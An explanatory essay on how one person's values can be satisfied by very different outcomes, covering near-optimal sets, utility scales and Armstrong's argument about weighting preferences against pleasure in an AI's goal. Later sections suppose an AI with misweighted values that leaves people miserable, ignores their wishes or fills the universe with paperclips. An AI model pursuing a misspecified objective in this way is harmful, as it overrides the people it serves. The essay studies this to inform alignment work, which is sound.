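# Can very different outcomes satisfy the same human values?

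## What does it mean for very different outcomes to satisfy the same person's values?

In ethics and the theory of choice, an outcome is a complete way things could turn out, for one life or for the whole world. Two outcomes can both satisfy a person's values and have almost nothing in common. The philosopher Joseph Raz described someone who could have a successful career as either a lawyer or a clarinettist, an example central to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*. She would spend her days on contracts and hearings in one life and on rehearsals and travel between concerts in the other, and she would know different people and probably live in a different town. Yet she could call either life good without being confused about her values.

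In 2019, Stuart Armstrong, who works on how to give AI systems human values, considered different ways of combining one person's preferences into a single goal, with more or less weight on her happiness relative to her other wishes. He argued that over a wide range of weights, the resulting futures would differ enormously but none would be a disaster. He called such outcomes "adequate", meaning that they avoid disasters and are clearly better than the results of pursuing a random goal. A more neutral word is "acceptable", which here means that an outcome meets some stated standard for satisfying the person's values, whatever that standard is.

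### Differences in fact and losses in value

Descriptive difference is how much two outcomes differ in their facts, regardless of what anyone thinks of them. A value function gives each outcome a number, higher for better, and value loss is how far an outcome's number falls below that of the best outcome. The claim that very different outcomes can satisfy the same person's values means that descriptive difference can be very large while value loss is small, or while value loss is undefined because the person's values do not settle how the outcomes compare.

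Very different outcomes can satisfy the same person's values without contradiction. Many philosophers accept that two situations cannot differ ethically unless they also differ in some other fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* gives the example of a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. It seems there could not be a second embezzlement exactly like the first in every other respect, except that it was right. But two situations may differ in thousands of other facts and still be ethically equal. Similarly, a value function gives each outcome only one number, but it can give the same number to different outcomes.

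A small change in the facts of a person's life can also make it much worse. Suppose the lawyer's life were the same except that the colleague she considers her closest friend secretly despises her and never lets her find out. The two lives would be almost identical, but if she values real friendship most, the second would be much worse.

Descriptive difference has no agreed unit, either. The two careers look far apart to someone who compares daily routines, and much closer to someone who counts friendships, years of health and hours of absorbing work. A sceptic can therefore reply that the two lives match in everything the person cares about. Sometimes that is right, and then the claim that very different outcomes satisfy her values is true but uninteresting, because she is indifferent to the features that vary. The claim is more interesting when the outcomes differ in the things she values,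 as when the legal career offers more security and the musical one more beauty.

### Five sources of multiplicity

One person could have many acceptable outcomes for any of the following reasons.

- Exact ties: two or more outcomes share the highest value. If all a clarinettist wants from a job is as many hours of playing as possible, two orchestras that offer the same top number of hours are both best.
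- Near-ties: some outcomes fall only slightly short of the best. *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways* (2025), a study in energy planning, deals with designs that cost a little more than the cheapest one and have a different structure.
- Incomparable outcomes: neither is better, and they are not equally good. Raz took the legal and musical careers to be like this.
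- Outcomes above a threshold: the person's standard is "good enough", and anything that clears it will do. Someone who needs two bedrooms within walking distance of work, at a rent she can pay, may take any flat that qualifies. To choose this way is to satisfice.
- Several equally defensible value functions, each with its own best outcome. A woman about to retire may have as much reason to rank her options by quiet as by company, and the first ranking puts a cottage on top while the second puts a flat in the city there.

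The first two have a simple mathematical form. *Extracting Alternative Solutions from Benders Decomposition* (2025), a paper on optimisation, treats problems in which the aim is to make some cost as low as possible. The exact alternatives are all the options whose cost equals the minimum. The approximate alternatives are all those whose cost stays within a tolerance of it, either a fixed amount or a percentage. Turned round for values, with $v^*$ as the highest available value and $\epsilon$ as the tolerance, the near-optimal set is

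$$\{x : v(x) \ge v^* - \epsilon\}.$$

If the tolerance $\epsilon$ is zero, only outcomes exactly tied for best count as near-best, and if it is high enough, every outcome does. Saying that someone has "many near-best outcomes" therefore means nothing unless the speaker specifies $\epsilon$.

Unlike a tolerance measured from the best outcome, a threshold can stay the same when the best outcome changes. Suppose the best available life scores 70, the tolerance is 10 points, and the person regards anything above 60 as good enough. A life that scores 65 passes both tests. If a new opportunity raises the best available score to 100, the life at 65 is no longer within 10 points of the best, but it is still good enough.

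### Rankings with and without gaps

All of this presupposes some ranking of outcomes, which may have gaps. A ranking is complete, meaning it has no gaps, if for any two outcomes at least one is at least as good as the other. It is transitive if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is at least as good as C. Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson state the basic result in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) that, for a finite set of options, a single value function can represent a ranking if and only if the ranking is complete and transitive.

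Completeness matters more here than transitivity, though transitivity also has critics. Steele and Stefánsson doubt, for instance, that everyone must be able to compare a world in which two more people learn to read with a world in which two more people reach the age of sixty. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains a choice, and a person may not have made such a judgement, or may have no grounds for one. If a preference were just a disposition to choose, completeness would follow, since a person who faces two options will end up with one of them.

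An incomplete ranking needs more than one value function to represent it faithfully. *Coordinate-free utility theory* (2025) traces the idea through work by Robert Aumann, Efe Ok and others. One outcome counts as at least as good as another only if every function in a family agrees that it is:

$$x \succeq y \quad \text{if and only if} \quad u(x) \ge u(y) \text{ for every } u \text{ in the family.}$$

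Suppose one function gives the lawyer's life 10, the clarinettist's 7 and a dull clerical job 4, while a second gives them 7, 10 and 5. The ranking places the clerical job last because both functions do. It doesn't rank the other two against each other, because the functions order them differently. Neither is optimal, since an optimal outcome must be at least as good as every other available one. Both are maximal, which means that no available outcome is better.

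The same family of utility functions can represent different situations. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) interprets it as one decision maker who is unsure of her future tastes or her future attitude to risk. On that reading, one of the functions may turn out to be hers, and if she becomes a lawyer and her tastes turn out to be the clarinettist's, she has lost something real. On another reading, her values do not rank the two careers, so there is no hidden loss of value for her to discover or regret. The formula is the same on both readings, so anyone who uses it to defend a plurality of good outcomes has to say which one they mean.

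Edward Szpilrajn proved that any partial ranking can be extended to a complete one, so the gaps can always be filled. Decision theorists who follow Richard Jeffrey allow a rational person's preferences to have gaps, so long as she could fill them without breaking the other rules. Each way of making incomplete values exact is called a precisification. But Szpilrajn's theorem gives her no reason to favour a precisification that puts the law first over one that puts music first.

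### How gambles measure amounts of value

A ranking, even a complete one, doesn't show how far apart the outcomes are. If someone ranks three outcomes, the numbers 10, 9.9 and 0 represent her ranking, and so do 10, 1 and 0. The middle outcome looks almost as good as the best on the first list and almost as bad as the worst on the second. Calling a loss small therefore requires a measure of the distance between outcomes as well as their order.

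The standard way to get one, due to Frank Ramsey and later to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, uses gambles. Steele and Stefánsson explain it with holidays. You prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Now consider a lottery with Cardiff and Amsterdam as its prizes, and raise the chance of Cardiff until you would be equally happy with the lottery or with a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens at three chances in four, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 0.75. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, it gets 4. The starting point and the unit are free, and everything else then follows. (The method assumes that people value a gamble at the average of its prizes, weighted by their chances, which is a substantive assumption about rational choice.)

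Fractions of the best come out of the same procedure. An outcome has half the value of the best if it is exactly as good as an even chance of the best and otherwise the zero point. In general, with $b$ as the best outcome and $z$ as the zero point, the fraction that $x$ achieves is

$$\frac{v(x) - v(z)}{v(b) - v(z)}.$$

The zero point appears twice in that formula, and moving it changes the answer. Suppose you also think Amsterdam is exactly as good as an even chance of Cardiff or a week in a hospital bed. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, the hospital is −1. If the hospital is the zero point instead, Bangkok rises from 75% of the best to 87.5% and Amsterdam rises from 0% to 50%, even though your preferences haven't changed. The ratio between losses stays the same, because Amsterdam falls four times as far short of Cardiff as Bangkok does on either scale.

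The stakes are larger when the outcomes are whole futures. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) set the value of human extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. They call a future "mostly-great" if it scores at least 0.5 and "near-best" if it scores at least 0.9. They consider a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at a time, wonderfully happy and free, with war replaced by bargaining. In a table of illustrative figures, one moral view values this future at 0.0001 and the worst feasible future at −1. If the worst feasible future were the zero point instead, the common-sense utopia would score a little over 0.5 and count as mostly-great. On another view in the table, the same change would raise its score from 0.8 to 0.9, making it near-best rather than only mostly-great.

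Extinction is a sensible zero for comparing the prevention of extinction with the improvement of futures in which humanity survives. It is much less clear what the zero should be for a single life. Death, the person's present circumstances and a life barely worth living are all candidates, and they give different percentages. Ratios of value are meaningful only where someone has argued for a privileged zero, as Steele and Stefánsson explain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*.

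A high fraction also doesn't show that an outcome is good. The traveller who ranks Cardiff first may love it or merely dislike it less than the alternatives, and she could make the same choices among holidays and lotteries in either case. Someone whose options are all miserable still has a best option, and perhaps several tied for best. We can't tell from the ranking alone whether any of them satisfies her values.

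### One person's many outcomes and many people's one

Disagreement between people is easy to mistake for evidence that very different outcomes could satisfy one person's values. Robert Nozick, arguing against the idea of a single utopia, listed dozens of figures as different as Elizabeth Taylor, Socrates, Thomas Edison and the Buddha, and asked whether one kind of life could be best for all of them, as Essential Scholars (2023) recounts. The natural answer is no, but each of them could still have exactly one best life.

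In *The framework for utopia*, Bader says that people can need different communities either because they hold different values or because they weigh shared values differently. Something similar to the second case can occur within one person who has not settled how much each of her values should count. Her case still needs its own argument, because she has to live with the whole outcome, whereas Nozick's people can form separate communities. In *Combining individual preference utility functions*, Armstrong also separates the two problems. He treats combining different people's values as a task that comes after synthesizing one person's preferences and has its own difficulties, such as preferences about how other people should live.

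The claim that very different outcomes can satisfy the same values is about a single person. Even if everyone shared the values of Raz's chooser and weighted them exactly as she does, so that all disagreement between people disappeared, she would still face the choice between law and the clarinet.

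## When does one fixed set of values have many best or nearly best outcomes?

A person can have several good but very different options for how to live even when her values are completely settled. If her value function stays fixed, whether she has one best outcome or many depends on the function's shape and on which outcomes are available. Armstrong's example in *very different very adequate outcomes* instead varies the weights between values.

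### When there is only one best outcome

Economists often guarantee a single best option by making two assumptions. The first is that the set of options is convex, meaning that any blend of two options is also an option. Someone who could spend ten hours a week on music or ten on painting could also spend seven on one and three on the other. The second is that the value function is strictly concave, meaning that a blend of two different options is always worth more than the weighted average of their values. Diminishing returns typically produce this shape, as when each extra hour of music adds less value than the hour before.

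Under these assumptions two options can't tie for best. If they did, an equal blend of them would be available and would be worth more than either. Levin and Rangel (2001), in *Useful Math for Microeconomics*, prove the same result from a weaker assumption, strict quasi-concavity, which requires only that a blend be worth more than the worse of the two options. For any two different options $x$ and $y$, and any $t$ between 0 and 1,

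$$v(tx + (1-t)y) > \min\{v(x), v(y)\}.$$

There may also be no best option. In Levin and Rangel's example, the options are all the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, and higher is better, so for any number there is a better one slightly above it. A best option does exist if the value function is continuous and the set of options is compact. For lists of amounts, compact means that the set is bounded and includes its boundary.

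Levin and Rangel show that if blends of two options are available and never worth less than the worse option, the best options form one unbroken region, so when two distant options tie for best, every blend of them does too. These assumptions can easily fail in large choices. Raz's chooser may find no firm that wants a part-time lawyer and no orchestra that wants a part-time clarinettist, or she may find both jobs and do badly at each. Two distant options can then both be best even if no blend of them is.

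### Where exact ties come from

The simplest ties for best come from perfect substitutes, which are goods a person would swap at a constant rate. Levin and Rangel describe a consumer who cares only about the total amount of two goods. If her budget is 10 and each good costs 1 per unit, she can buy ten units of the first, ten of the second, or any mix that adds up to ten, and all of these choices are best.

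Satiation also produces ties. Say someone has 100 free hours a month for music and painting, and more than 30 hours of either adds no value. Any division that gives each activity at least 30 hours is best, so 30 hours of music and 70 of painting is as good as the reverse.

Symmetry can also produce more than one best outcome. Suppose someone divides 100 hours a month between music and painting, and her value function treats the two alike. Then 20 hours of music and 80 of painting are worth as much as 80 of music and 20 of painting. If the best split is uneven, the reverse split is equally good, so only an even split can be the single best. If she values specialisation, she might score a month with $x$ hours of music as $x^2 + (100-x)^2$. Her two best months are then all music and all painting, and the even split is the worst.

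Some symmetric solutions differ only in their labels. *On Diverse Solutions to Max-k-CSP and Bounded Degree k-SAT* (2026) discusses Max-Cut, the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Swapping the names of the two groups in a best division changes every point's label, so the two solutions are as different as possible when compared by label, even though the division is the same. Any measure of descriptive difference between lives likewise needs a safeguard against counting a change of description as a change in the life.

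Small changes in values can also break exact ties. *Extension Of The Bauer's Maximum Principle For Compact Metrizable Sets* (2018) proves that, within a broad class of functions on a compact set, a "generic" function has a unique maximum. This implies that every function in the class, even one with many ties, has others arbitrarily close to it with only one best point, but it doesn't tell us how probable ties are. Suppose someone counts every hour of music or painting as one point, so that all ways of dividing her 100 hours a month between them tie. If each hour of music is instead worth 1.01 points, a month of only music is uniquely best at 101, but a month of only painting still scores 100, which is nearly as good. The claim that very different outcomes can satisfy the same values is therefore more secure if it relies on near-ties.

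### How wide the near-optimal set is

Let $x$ again be the hours of music out of 100, with the rest for painting. With a tolerance of 5%, the near-optimal set contains every division worth at least 95% of the best. The table compares five value functions. Its last column is about a gamble between an even split and a month of only painting. It gives the probability of the even split that would make the gamble exactly as good as a guaranteed 20 hours of music.

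| Value function | Best hours of music | Hours of music with at least 95% of the best value | Chance of an even split that matches a sure 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{100-x}$ | 50 | about 20 to 80 | 82% |
| $\sqrt{x(100-x)}$ | 50 | about 34 to 66 | 80% |
| $x(100-x)$ | 50 | about 39 to 61 | 64% |
| The smaller of $x$ and $100-x$ | 50 | 47.5 to 52.5 | 40% |
| $x + (100-x)$ | any | 0 to 100 | any chance |

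In the third row, the product $x(100-x)$ equals $2500 - (x-50)^2$, so its highest value is 2500, and 95% of that is 2375. A division reaches 2375 when $(x-50)^2$ is at most 125, which means $x$ is within about 11 hours of 50.

Each of the first four functions has a unique best division, but in the first row about three fifths of all possible divisions are near-optimal. A function can therefore have a unique best outcome and also many very different outcomes that are almost as good.

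Those four functions also rank the divisions in the same order, since under each of them a division is better the closer it is to 50. The second function is the square root of the third. Taking a square root keeps positive numbers in the same order but brings their ratios closer to 1, so a division with 90.25% of the best product has 95% of the best square root. As a result, the range of nearly best divisions widens from 39–61 to 34–66. If we knew only the person's ranking, we couldn't say whether 30 hours of music was nearly best.

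Her attitude to gambles can settle it, as the last column shows. If she would give up a sure 20 hours of music only for a gamble with more than a 64% chance of an even split, the product fits her better than its square root does. Gambles may not be the only way to measure such distances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a method without gambles that Alt published in 1936.

The choice of zero point matters here too. A month spent only painting scores 10 out of a possible 14.1 under $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{100-x}$, so even the worst division has 71% of the best value. The worst division scores 0 under the next three functions. If the worst division also counted as 0 under the first function, the near-optimal range would shrink from 20–80 to about 33–67.

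### Smooth peaks and sharp ones

A smooth peak is almost level near the top, so small departures from the best outcome reduce its value very little. With the product $x(100-x)$, moving $d$ hours away from the even split loses a fraction $(d/50)^2$ of the best value, which is 1% for five hours and 4% for ten. When the value is the smaller of $x$ and $100-x$, the peak is a sharp corner and the fraction lost is $d/50$, which is 10% for five hours and 20% for ten.

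v. Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973), in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, analysed a yes-no decision task and called the maxima they were studying "inevitably quite flat". That can't be true of every value function, because some have corners. Someone who needs two things in fixed proportion, such as a medicine and the drug that makes it tolerable, may lose a great deal from a small imbalance.

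We can also fix how different the outcomes must be and calculate how much worse than the best they then have to be. *Disjoint Tours and the Price of Diversity* (2025) does this for problems such as finding several round trips through the same places with no leg in common. Its "price of diversity" is the cost of the worst solution in the best such collection divided by the cost of the single best solution, for the instance of the problem where that ratio is largest. In the music and painting example, suppose the person wants two plans whose hours of music differ by at least 60. The best pair has 20 hours of music in one plan and 80 in the other. Each plan loses about 5% of the best value under $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{100-x}$, 36% under the product and 60% under the smaller of the two amounts.

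### Searching for very different near-optimal outcomes

Energy planners can study near-optimal sets in detail because they can calculate a system's total cost. Neumann and Brown (2019), in *The Near-Optimal Feasible Space of a Renewable Power System Model*, first found the cheapest fully renewable electricity system for a model of Europe with 100 regions. They then allowed costs up to a fixed limit above that minimum, such as 4%, and searched for the designs with the least and the most of each technology.

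Spending only 0.5% more than the minimum cost allowed onshore wind capacity to vary by about 200 gigawatts either way. For 4% more than the minimum, Europe could do without onshore wind. Doing without offshore wind cost 7.5% more, and doing without solar panels 10% more. But no design within 10% of the minimum could do without both onshore and offshore wind, and every one needed some hydrogen storage and some new transmission capacity. Near the cheapest design, then, onshore and offshore wind are almost perfect substitutes for each other, but other power sources can't cheaply replace both.

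A wide range for each feature on its own can therefore be misleading. A person might live almost as well as possible without music, or without painting, but much worse with neither. Neumann and Brown call investments that appear in all near-optimal designs "must-haves" and investments that appear in none "must-avoids." A person's near-optimal lives could also have must-haves and must-avoids.

Planners have a reason to choose a design that costs slightly more than the cheapest one. Their cost function omits things they care about, such as public acceptance of wind turbines, and the more expensive design may do better on those. The value function of the person in these examples already includes everything she cares about, so an outcome 4% below the best is worse for her, and she has no similar reason to choose it.

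Other search methods push each new design away from the earlier ones. One of them, Hop-Skip-Jump, looks for a near-optimal design that uses as little as possible of what earlier designs used. *ORACLE* (Turan, Moret and Bardow, 2025) compared several such methods on a model of the Swiss energy system and found that the usual shortcuts missed large areas of the near-optimal set. A handful of similar results from a search is therefore weak evidence that no other good options exist.

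Their own method keeps two regions, an inner one that contains only near-optimal designs and an outer one that contains all of them. At each step it finds the point of the outer region farthest from the inner one, then the near-optimal design closest to that point. It uses this design to expand the inner region and, where possible, shrink the outer one, and stops when the gap between the two is small enough. In *G-ORACLE*, Hajikazemi and Steinke (2026) proved that one of the farthest points is always a corner of the outer region, which makes it much easier to find. In their test on a European electricity model, the old way of finding it took more than 8 hours by the 94th round, while the new way never took more than 7 seconds in 247 rounds.

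### Two distant peaks

These last two methods assume that every blend of two near-optimal designs is itself near-optimal. That assumption fails if a value function has two separate peaks. Suppose a legal career is worth 100 to someone, a musical career 99, and an even mixture of the two 40. Law is the single best outcome, but with a tolerance of 2 points, the near-optimal set consists of two separate regions, one around each career. A method that filled in the space between them would wrongly include the even mixture.

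A small change in this value function can make a very different outcome the best one. If law loses 0.6 points and music gains 0.6, they score 99.4 and 99.6, and music becomes the best career. But the highest available value falls only from 100 to 99.6, and if she stays in law she loses just 0.2 points under the new function.

Claude Berge's 1959 maximum theorem covers such cases. As Levin and Rangel state it, if the value function is continuous, and the set of options is compact and changes continuously, the best available value also changes continuously. The set of best options is only upper semi-continuous, which means that a small enough change can't create a best option far from all the old ones but can eliminate some of them. If the peaks are at 100 and 99, a change of less than half a point to each score is small enough. If the two careers tie exactly, even a tiny change that favours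 one eliminates the other from the set of best options.

Levin and Rangel's consumer makes the same jump. If the first good costs 1 and the second 0.99, she buys only the second, but if the price of the second rises to 1.01, she buys only the first. She goes from buying none of the first good to buying ten, though the total amount she can buy falls only from about 10.1 to 10. Changing the weights among a person's values can have a similar effect.

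If every version of the function has a unique best outcome, as strict quasi-concavity on a convex set guarantees, then under the conditions of Berge's theorem the best outcome also moves continuously as the function changes. We can't assume this in other cases. *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (2024), a paper on statistical learning, calls continuity of the best points "a strong condition and difficult to verify in practice".

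A small change in how outcomes are scored can change the set of best outcomes much more than the set of nearly best ones. *Stability and Continuity in Robust Linear and Linear Semi-Infinite Optimization* (2015) gives a theorem by Rockafellar and Wets about minimising convex functions, which also applies to maximising concave ones. If the function changes slightly, the set of options within a fixed tolerance of the best moves by at most a proportionate amount, although this limit becomes looser as the tolerance shrinks. For instance, when each hour of music gains its extra hundredth of a point, the set of best divisions shrinks from all of them to one, but every division is still within one point of the best.

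The theorem doesn't apply to the two careers because their value function isn't concave. If law scores 100 and the tolerance is 2 points, the whole separate region around music leaves the near-optimal set as soon as its peak falls below 98.

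## How far can the weights among a person's values change before the result becomes bad?

The weights among a person's values are part of her value function, so changing them can change which outcome is best. In his 2019 argument, Armstrong imagined an AI that maximises

$$U(q) = qU_p + (1-q)U_h.$$

Here $U_p$ measures how well an outcome satisfies a person's preferences, $U_h$ measures her pleasure, and $q$ is the weight on preferences. At a $q$ of 5%, she would generally be content, and the AI would follow her preferences as long as they didn't make her unhappy. At 95%, the AI would carry out any preference that didn't cause her huge misery. He expected enormous differences between outcomes in this range, but no disasters, and he thought few people would risk the survival of the universe to move $q$ within it.

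Armstrong did fear the extremes. He thought a $q$ close to 0 would clearly be a disaster, because people would be happy but their wishes would no longer affect anything. With $q$ close to 1, they might be permanently miserable while the AI satisfied all their preferences. Most people's preferences include a wish for pleasure, which gives some protection, but Armstrong pointed out that people can be miserable and still unwilling to choose otherwise, as in some forms of depression.

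The argument also requires the two values to conflict. If a pill could make someone happy without interfering with anything else she wanted, the AI could maximise both values at once, and changing $q$ would no longer produce very different outcomes.

### Dividing 100 units between two values

Armstrong didn't say how much of each value would remain at 5%, but a simple example can give some numbers. Suppose the AI has 100 units of resources. It spends $x$ on preferences and the rest on pleasure, and both values respond to resources in the same way.

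Start with square-root returns, so that $U_p = \sqrt{x}$ and $U_h = \sqrt{100-x}$. At the best division, moving a little from one value to the other gains nothing, which means that $q/\sqrt{x} = (1-q)/\sqrt{100-x}$. Solving for $x$ gives

$$x = \frac{100q^2}{q^2 + (1-q)^2}.$$

When $q$ is 30%, preferences get 15.5 units and reach 39% of their maximum, while pleasure reaches 92% of its maximum. When $q$ is 5%, preferences get about 0.3 units and reach 5% of their maximum.

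With linear returns, where every unit adds the same amount, the AI puts everything into pleasure if $q$ is 49% and everything into preferences if $q$ is 51%. At exactly 50%, every split between the two is equally good.

Returns can also level off early. If $x$ units are worth $1 - e^{-x/5}$, the first 15 units provide 95% of the possible benefit, and the best division is $x = 50 + 2.5\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$. Raising $q$ from 5% to 95% raises $x$ only from about 43 to 57. Replacing the 5 in the exponent with 15 makes returns level off more slowly.

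The last column of the table shows the share of the best available value that the person loses if the right weight on preferences is 95% but the AI uses 5%. The zero point is the outcome in which neither value gets any resources.

| Value of $x$ units | Best $x$ at $q$ = 5% | Best $x$ at $q$ = 95% | Preferences at $q$ = 5%, as a share of their maximum | Loss from using 5% if 95% is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
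| $x$ | 0 | 100 | 0% | 95% |
| $\sqrt{x}$ | 0.3 | 99.7 | 5% | 90% |
| $1-e^{-x/15}$ | 28 | 72 | 85% | 13% |
| $1-e^{-x/5}$ | 43 | 57 | over 99.9% | 0.02% |

Outcomes can be very different with only small losses to each value, but only for some patterns of returns. With linear or square-root returns, the outcomes at the two ends of Armstrong's range are very different, but each almost abandons one of the values. When returns level off fastest, neither value loses much, but the outcomes are not very different. Only $1-e^{-x/15}$ comes close to what Armstrong described, and even there the 13% loss is not trivial.

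A narrower range of weights gives better results. With square-root returns, any $q$ between about 34% and 66% leads to one of the divisions from 20 to 80 that were nearly best for music and painting. These outcomes still differ a lot, but if equal weights are right, none loses more than 5% of the best possible value.

The table shows only the best outcome for each set of weights. Under $1-e^{-x/5}$, every division between 25 and 75 leaves both values above 99% of their maximum, so many quite different divisions are nearly best. But changing $q$ within Armstrong's range never makes most of them the best.

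### Why should 5% be enough?

Wei Dai asked Armstrong why 5% wasn't already too close to 0, if being close to 0 meant disaster. He suggested that if lowering $q$ from 100% to 5% halved $U_p$, and $U_p$ turned out to be the correct value function, the result would be as bad as a 50% risk of extinction. This comparison gives extinction a value of zero and treats the certain loss of a share of value as equal to the same probability of losing all of it. By that measure, the change in $q$ is as bad as a 95% risk of extinction under square-root returns, because $U_p$ falls to 5% of its maximum. Under returns of $1-e^{-x/5}$, the loss is negligible.

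Armstrong agreed that his argument was loose, but he didn't accept that either function could be the correct one. He replied that people care somewhat about both things, and that their values are too poorly defined for any particular $q$ to be true. They can judge a choice of $q$ only by their other, equally underdefined preferences. He also argued for avoiding the extremes, because people seem to mind losing something they value more than they welcome gaining it, and because maximising one preference tends to push the others to extreme levels. He concluded that a mixture in which every preference has some real influence represents people better than any single preference does. He conceded that raising a preference's weight from 1% to 5% might not give it much more influence.

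If no weight is correct, the last column of the table doesn't measure a real loss, and we should ask how well the outcome serves each value. The square-root case is still bad by that test, because preferences reach only 5% of their maximum. A person's weights may also be only partly unsettled. If she is sure that preferences deserve at least half the weight, then a $q$ of 5% is a mistake, and with square-root returns it loses at least a quarter of the best available value.

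The weight at which the AI stops spending on preferences depends on the returns, and 5% is not special in any of these cases. With linear returns, the AI spends nothing on preferences at any weight below 50%. Under $1-e^{-x/15}$ it spends nothing only below about 0.13%, and under $1-e^{-x/5}$ only below about two parts in a billion. With square-root returns, the AI always spends something on preferences, but at low weights they reach only a share of their maximum roughly equal to $q$.

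Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, show that equal changes in the weight between two values can change the result by very different amounts. They trained a small language model to summarise Reddit posts, with one score for quality and another for factual faithfulness. When they spaced the weights evenly, the largest step between neighbouring results was about 5.9 times the smallest. Their method estimates how fast the results change and adjusts the weights to match, which reduced the ratio to 2.9. For evenly spaced weights, the ratio was about 1.75 in a simulated task that trades fishing against gathering wood, and 17 in one that trades the value of treasure against travel time. A range of safe weights found for one pair of values may therefore be quite wrong for another pair.

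### The shape of the trade-off frontier

The trade-off frontier is the set of outcomes in which no change could serve one value better without serving another worse. Armstrong discussed its shape in *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019), which is about Goodhart's problem, the danger that pursuing an imperfect stand-in for a goal will damage the goal. He argued that if the frontier is rounded, a middle outcome gives every value something, and small errors in the weights have small effects. If it is flat, middle outcomes are just mixtures of the extremes, and a small error is likely to push the result to one extreme.

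In the square-root example, the frontier is a quarter circle when each value is plotted as a share of its maximum. If equal weights are right, giving one value a weight of 45% instead of 50% lowers the weighted total by 0.5% from its best, and a weight of 40% lowers it by 2%.

When returns are linear, the frontier is a straight line, so a small error in the weights can completely change the outcome with little loss of value. If the right weight on preferences is 51% and the AI uses 49%, it moves all 100 units from preferences to pleasure, but the person loses only 4% of the best value. This assumes that her values add up linearly. If she needs some of each, the same error could be terrible. Larger errors do more damage even in the linear case. If the AI uses 40% when 60% is right, she loses a third of the best value, compared with 8% under square-root returns.

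The weights determine the slope of the frontier at the best outcome, so where the frontier bends sharply, many different weights select almost the same point. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) reports this effect in the design of a beam supported at one end, where using less material makes the beam less stiff. With 100 evenly spaced weights, the designs clustered where the frontier was most curved. The frontier for $1-e^{-x/5}$ is almost a right-angled corner, so nearly all the weights select a point close to it.

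A frontier can also bend inward, so that compromises are worse than a mixture of the extremes. Suppose one option gives preferences 100 and pleasure 0, another gives them 0 and 100, and a compromise gives each 45. No weights make the compromise best, because it always scores 45 and at least one extreme always scores 50 or more. In the tests in *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026), a weighted sum on an inward-bending frontier only switched between the two ends, while other ways of combining the objectives could select points in between.

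If the compromise instead gives each value 55, it is best for any $q$ between 45% and 55%. If it gives each 95, it is best throughout Armstrong's range from 5% to 95%. The exact weights then hardly matter, but only because all weights in that range lead to the same outcome.

Even when the weights are fixed, several outcomes may tie for best. Klemenc and Scagliotti (2026), in *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization*, proved that for almost every set of weights, all the outcomes that tie for best also tie on each individual value. With two values, there are at most countably many exceptions, and in the linear example the only one is a weight of 50%. So the tied outcomes may differ greatly in their facts, but they almost always balance the person's values in the same way.

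### Trade between values, and conflict

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), Abram Demski argued that a weight sets the rate at which one value trades against another, so a weight of 30% doesn't reserve 30% of the resources for a value. In the worst case, he wrote, a value needs more than half the total weight to be sure of any consideration. He imagined an AI that gives equal weight to making paperclips and making staples. It has no reason to make half of each, and if objects that serve as both are less efficient to produce, it may fill the universe with only one of the two.

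Armstrong replied that this kind of neglect happens only if the value is roughly linear in resources. If losing a key ingredient would sharply reduce the value, the AI will avoid losing it. Demski was reluctant to rely on an assumption about resources. He put more hope in the considerable overlap between plausible accounts of a person's values, which must all fit the same evidence about her, but he doubted that this would be quite enough.

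In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong describes a robot that earns a reward for each turn it spends in the correct square, left or right. The robot assigns a 50.1% chance to left being correct and 49.9% to right, and these probabilities work like weights, so it goes left and stays there. If the reward in each square shrinks with repeated visits, even slowly, and the robot discounts later rewards, its best plan is to keep returning to both squares.

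Armstrong then added squares that serve both possible rewards. One gives 0.7 by the left-hand reward and 0.5 by the right-hand one, and its mirror image gives the reverse. The robot's best choice is now the 0.7 and 0.5 square, with an expected reward of about 0.6 per turn instead of 0.501. There are gains from trade here, because accepting a little less of one reward yields a lot more of the other.

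In another version, one square gives 1.5 by the left-hand reward and −0.1 by the right-hand one, and a second square again reverses these values. The robot chooses the first square, although it is worse than nothing by the right-hand reward. Armstrong at first described such cases as negative-sum, but corrected the post after a reader pointed out that the two numbers add up to 1.4, more than the 1.2 available from trade. The case is bad because the best square for one reward is harmful by the other.

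He expected this more often from antagonistic values than from values that merely compete for resources. His example of antagonistic values was a wish to keep people happy and negative utilitarianism, the view that what matters is reducing suffering. With such values, even a moderate error in the weights could lead to an outcome that is terrible according to one of them. When values merely compete, more of one usually means less of the other. More time for music leaves less for painting, for example, but it doesn't make the painting worse than having none.

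### Putting values on a common scale

John Wentworth objected to Armstrong's model on the grounds of scaling and unequal tails. The unit of a value function is arbitrary, so we could multiply $U_p$ by 100, and a weight of 5% would then have the effect that 84% had before. The range from 5% to 95% is therefore meaningless until someone normalises the two functions (puts them on a common scale).

A value function's rare, extreme scores (its tails) can cause problems even after normalisation. Suppose a miserable life scores 0 for both preferences and pleasure, an ordinary good life scores 1 for both, and a life of artificial bliss scores 0 for preferences and 1000 for pleasure. Bliss wins unless $q$ is above 99.9%. If we rescale both values to run from 0 to 1, the good life scores 1 for preferences and 0.001 for pleasure, and it wins whenever $q$ is above about 50%. This threshold is much lower,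 but if $q$ were 40%, the AI would still choose bliss and ignore her preferences completely.

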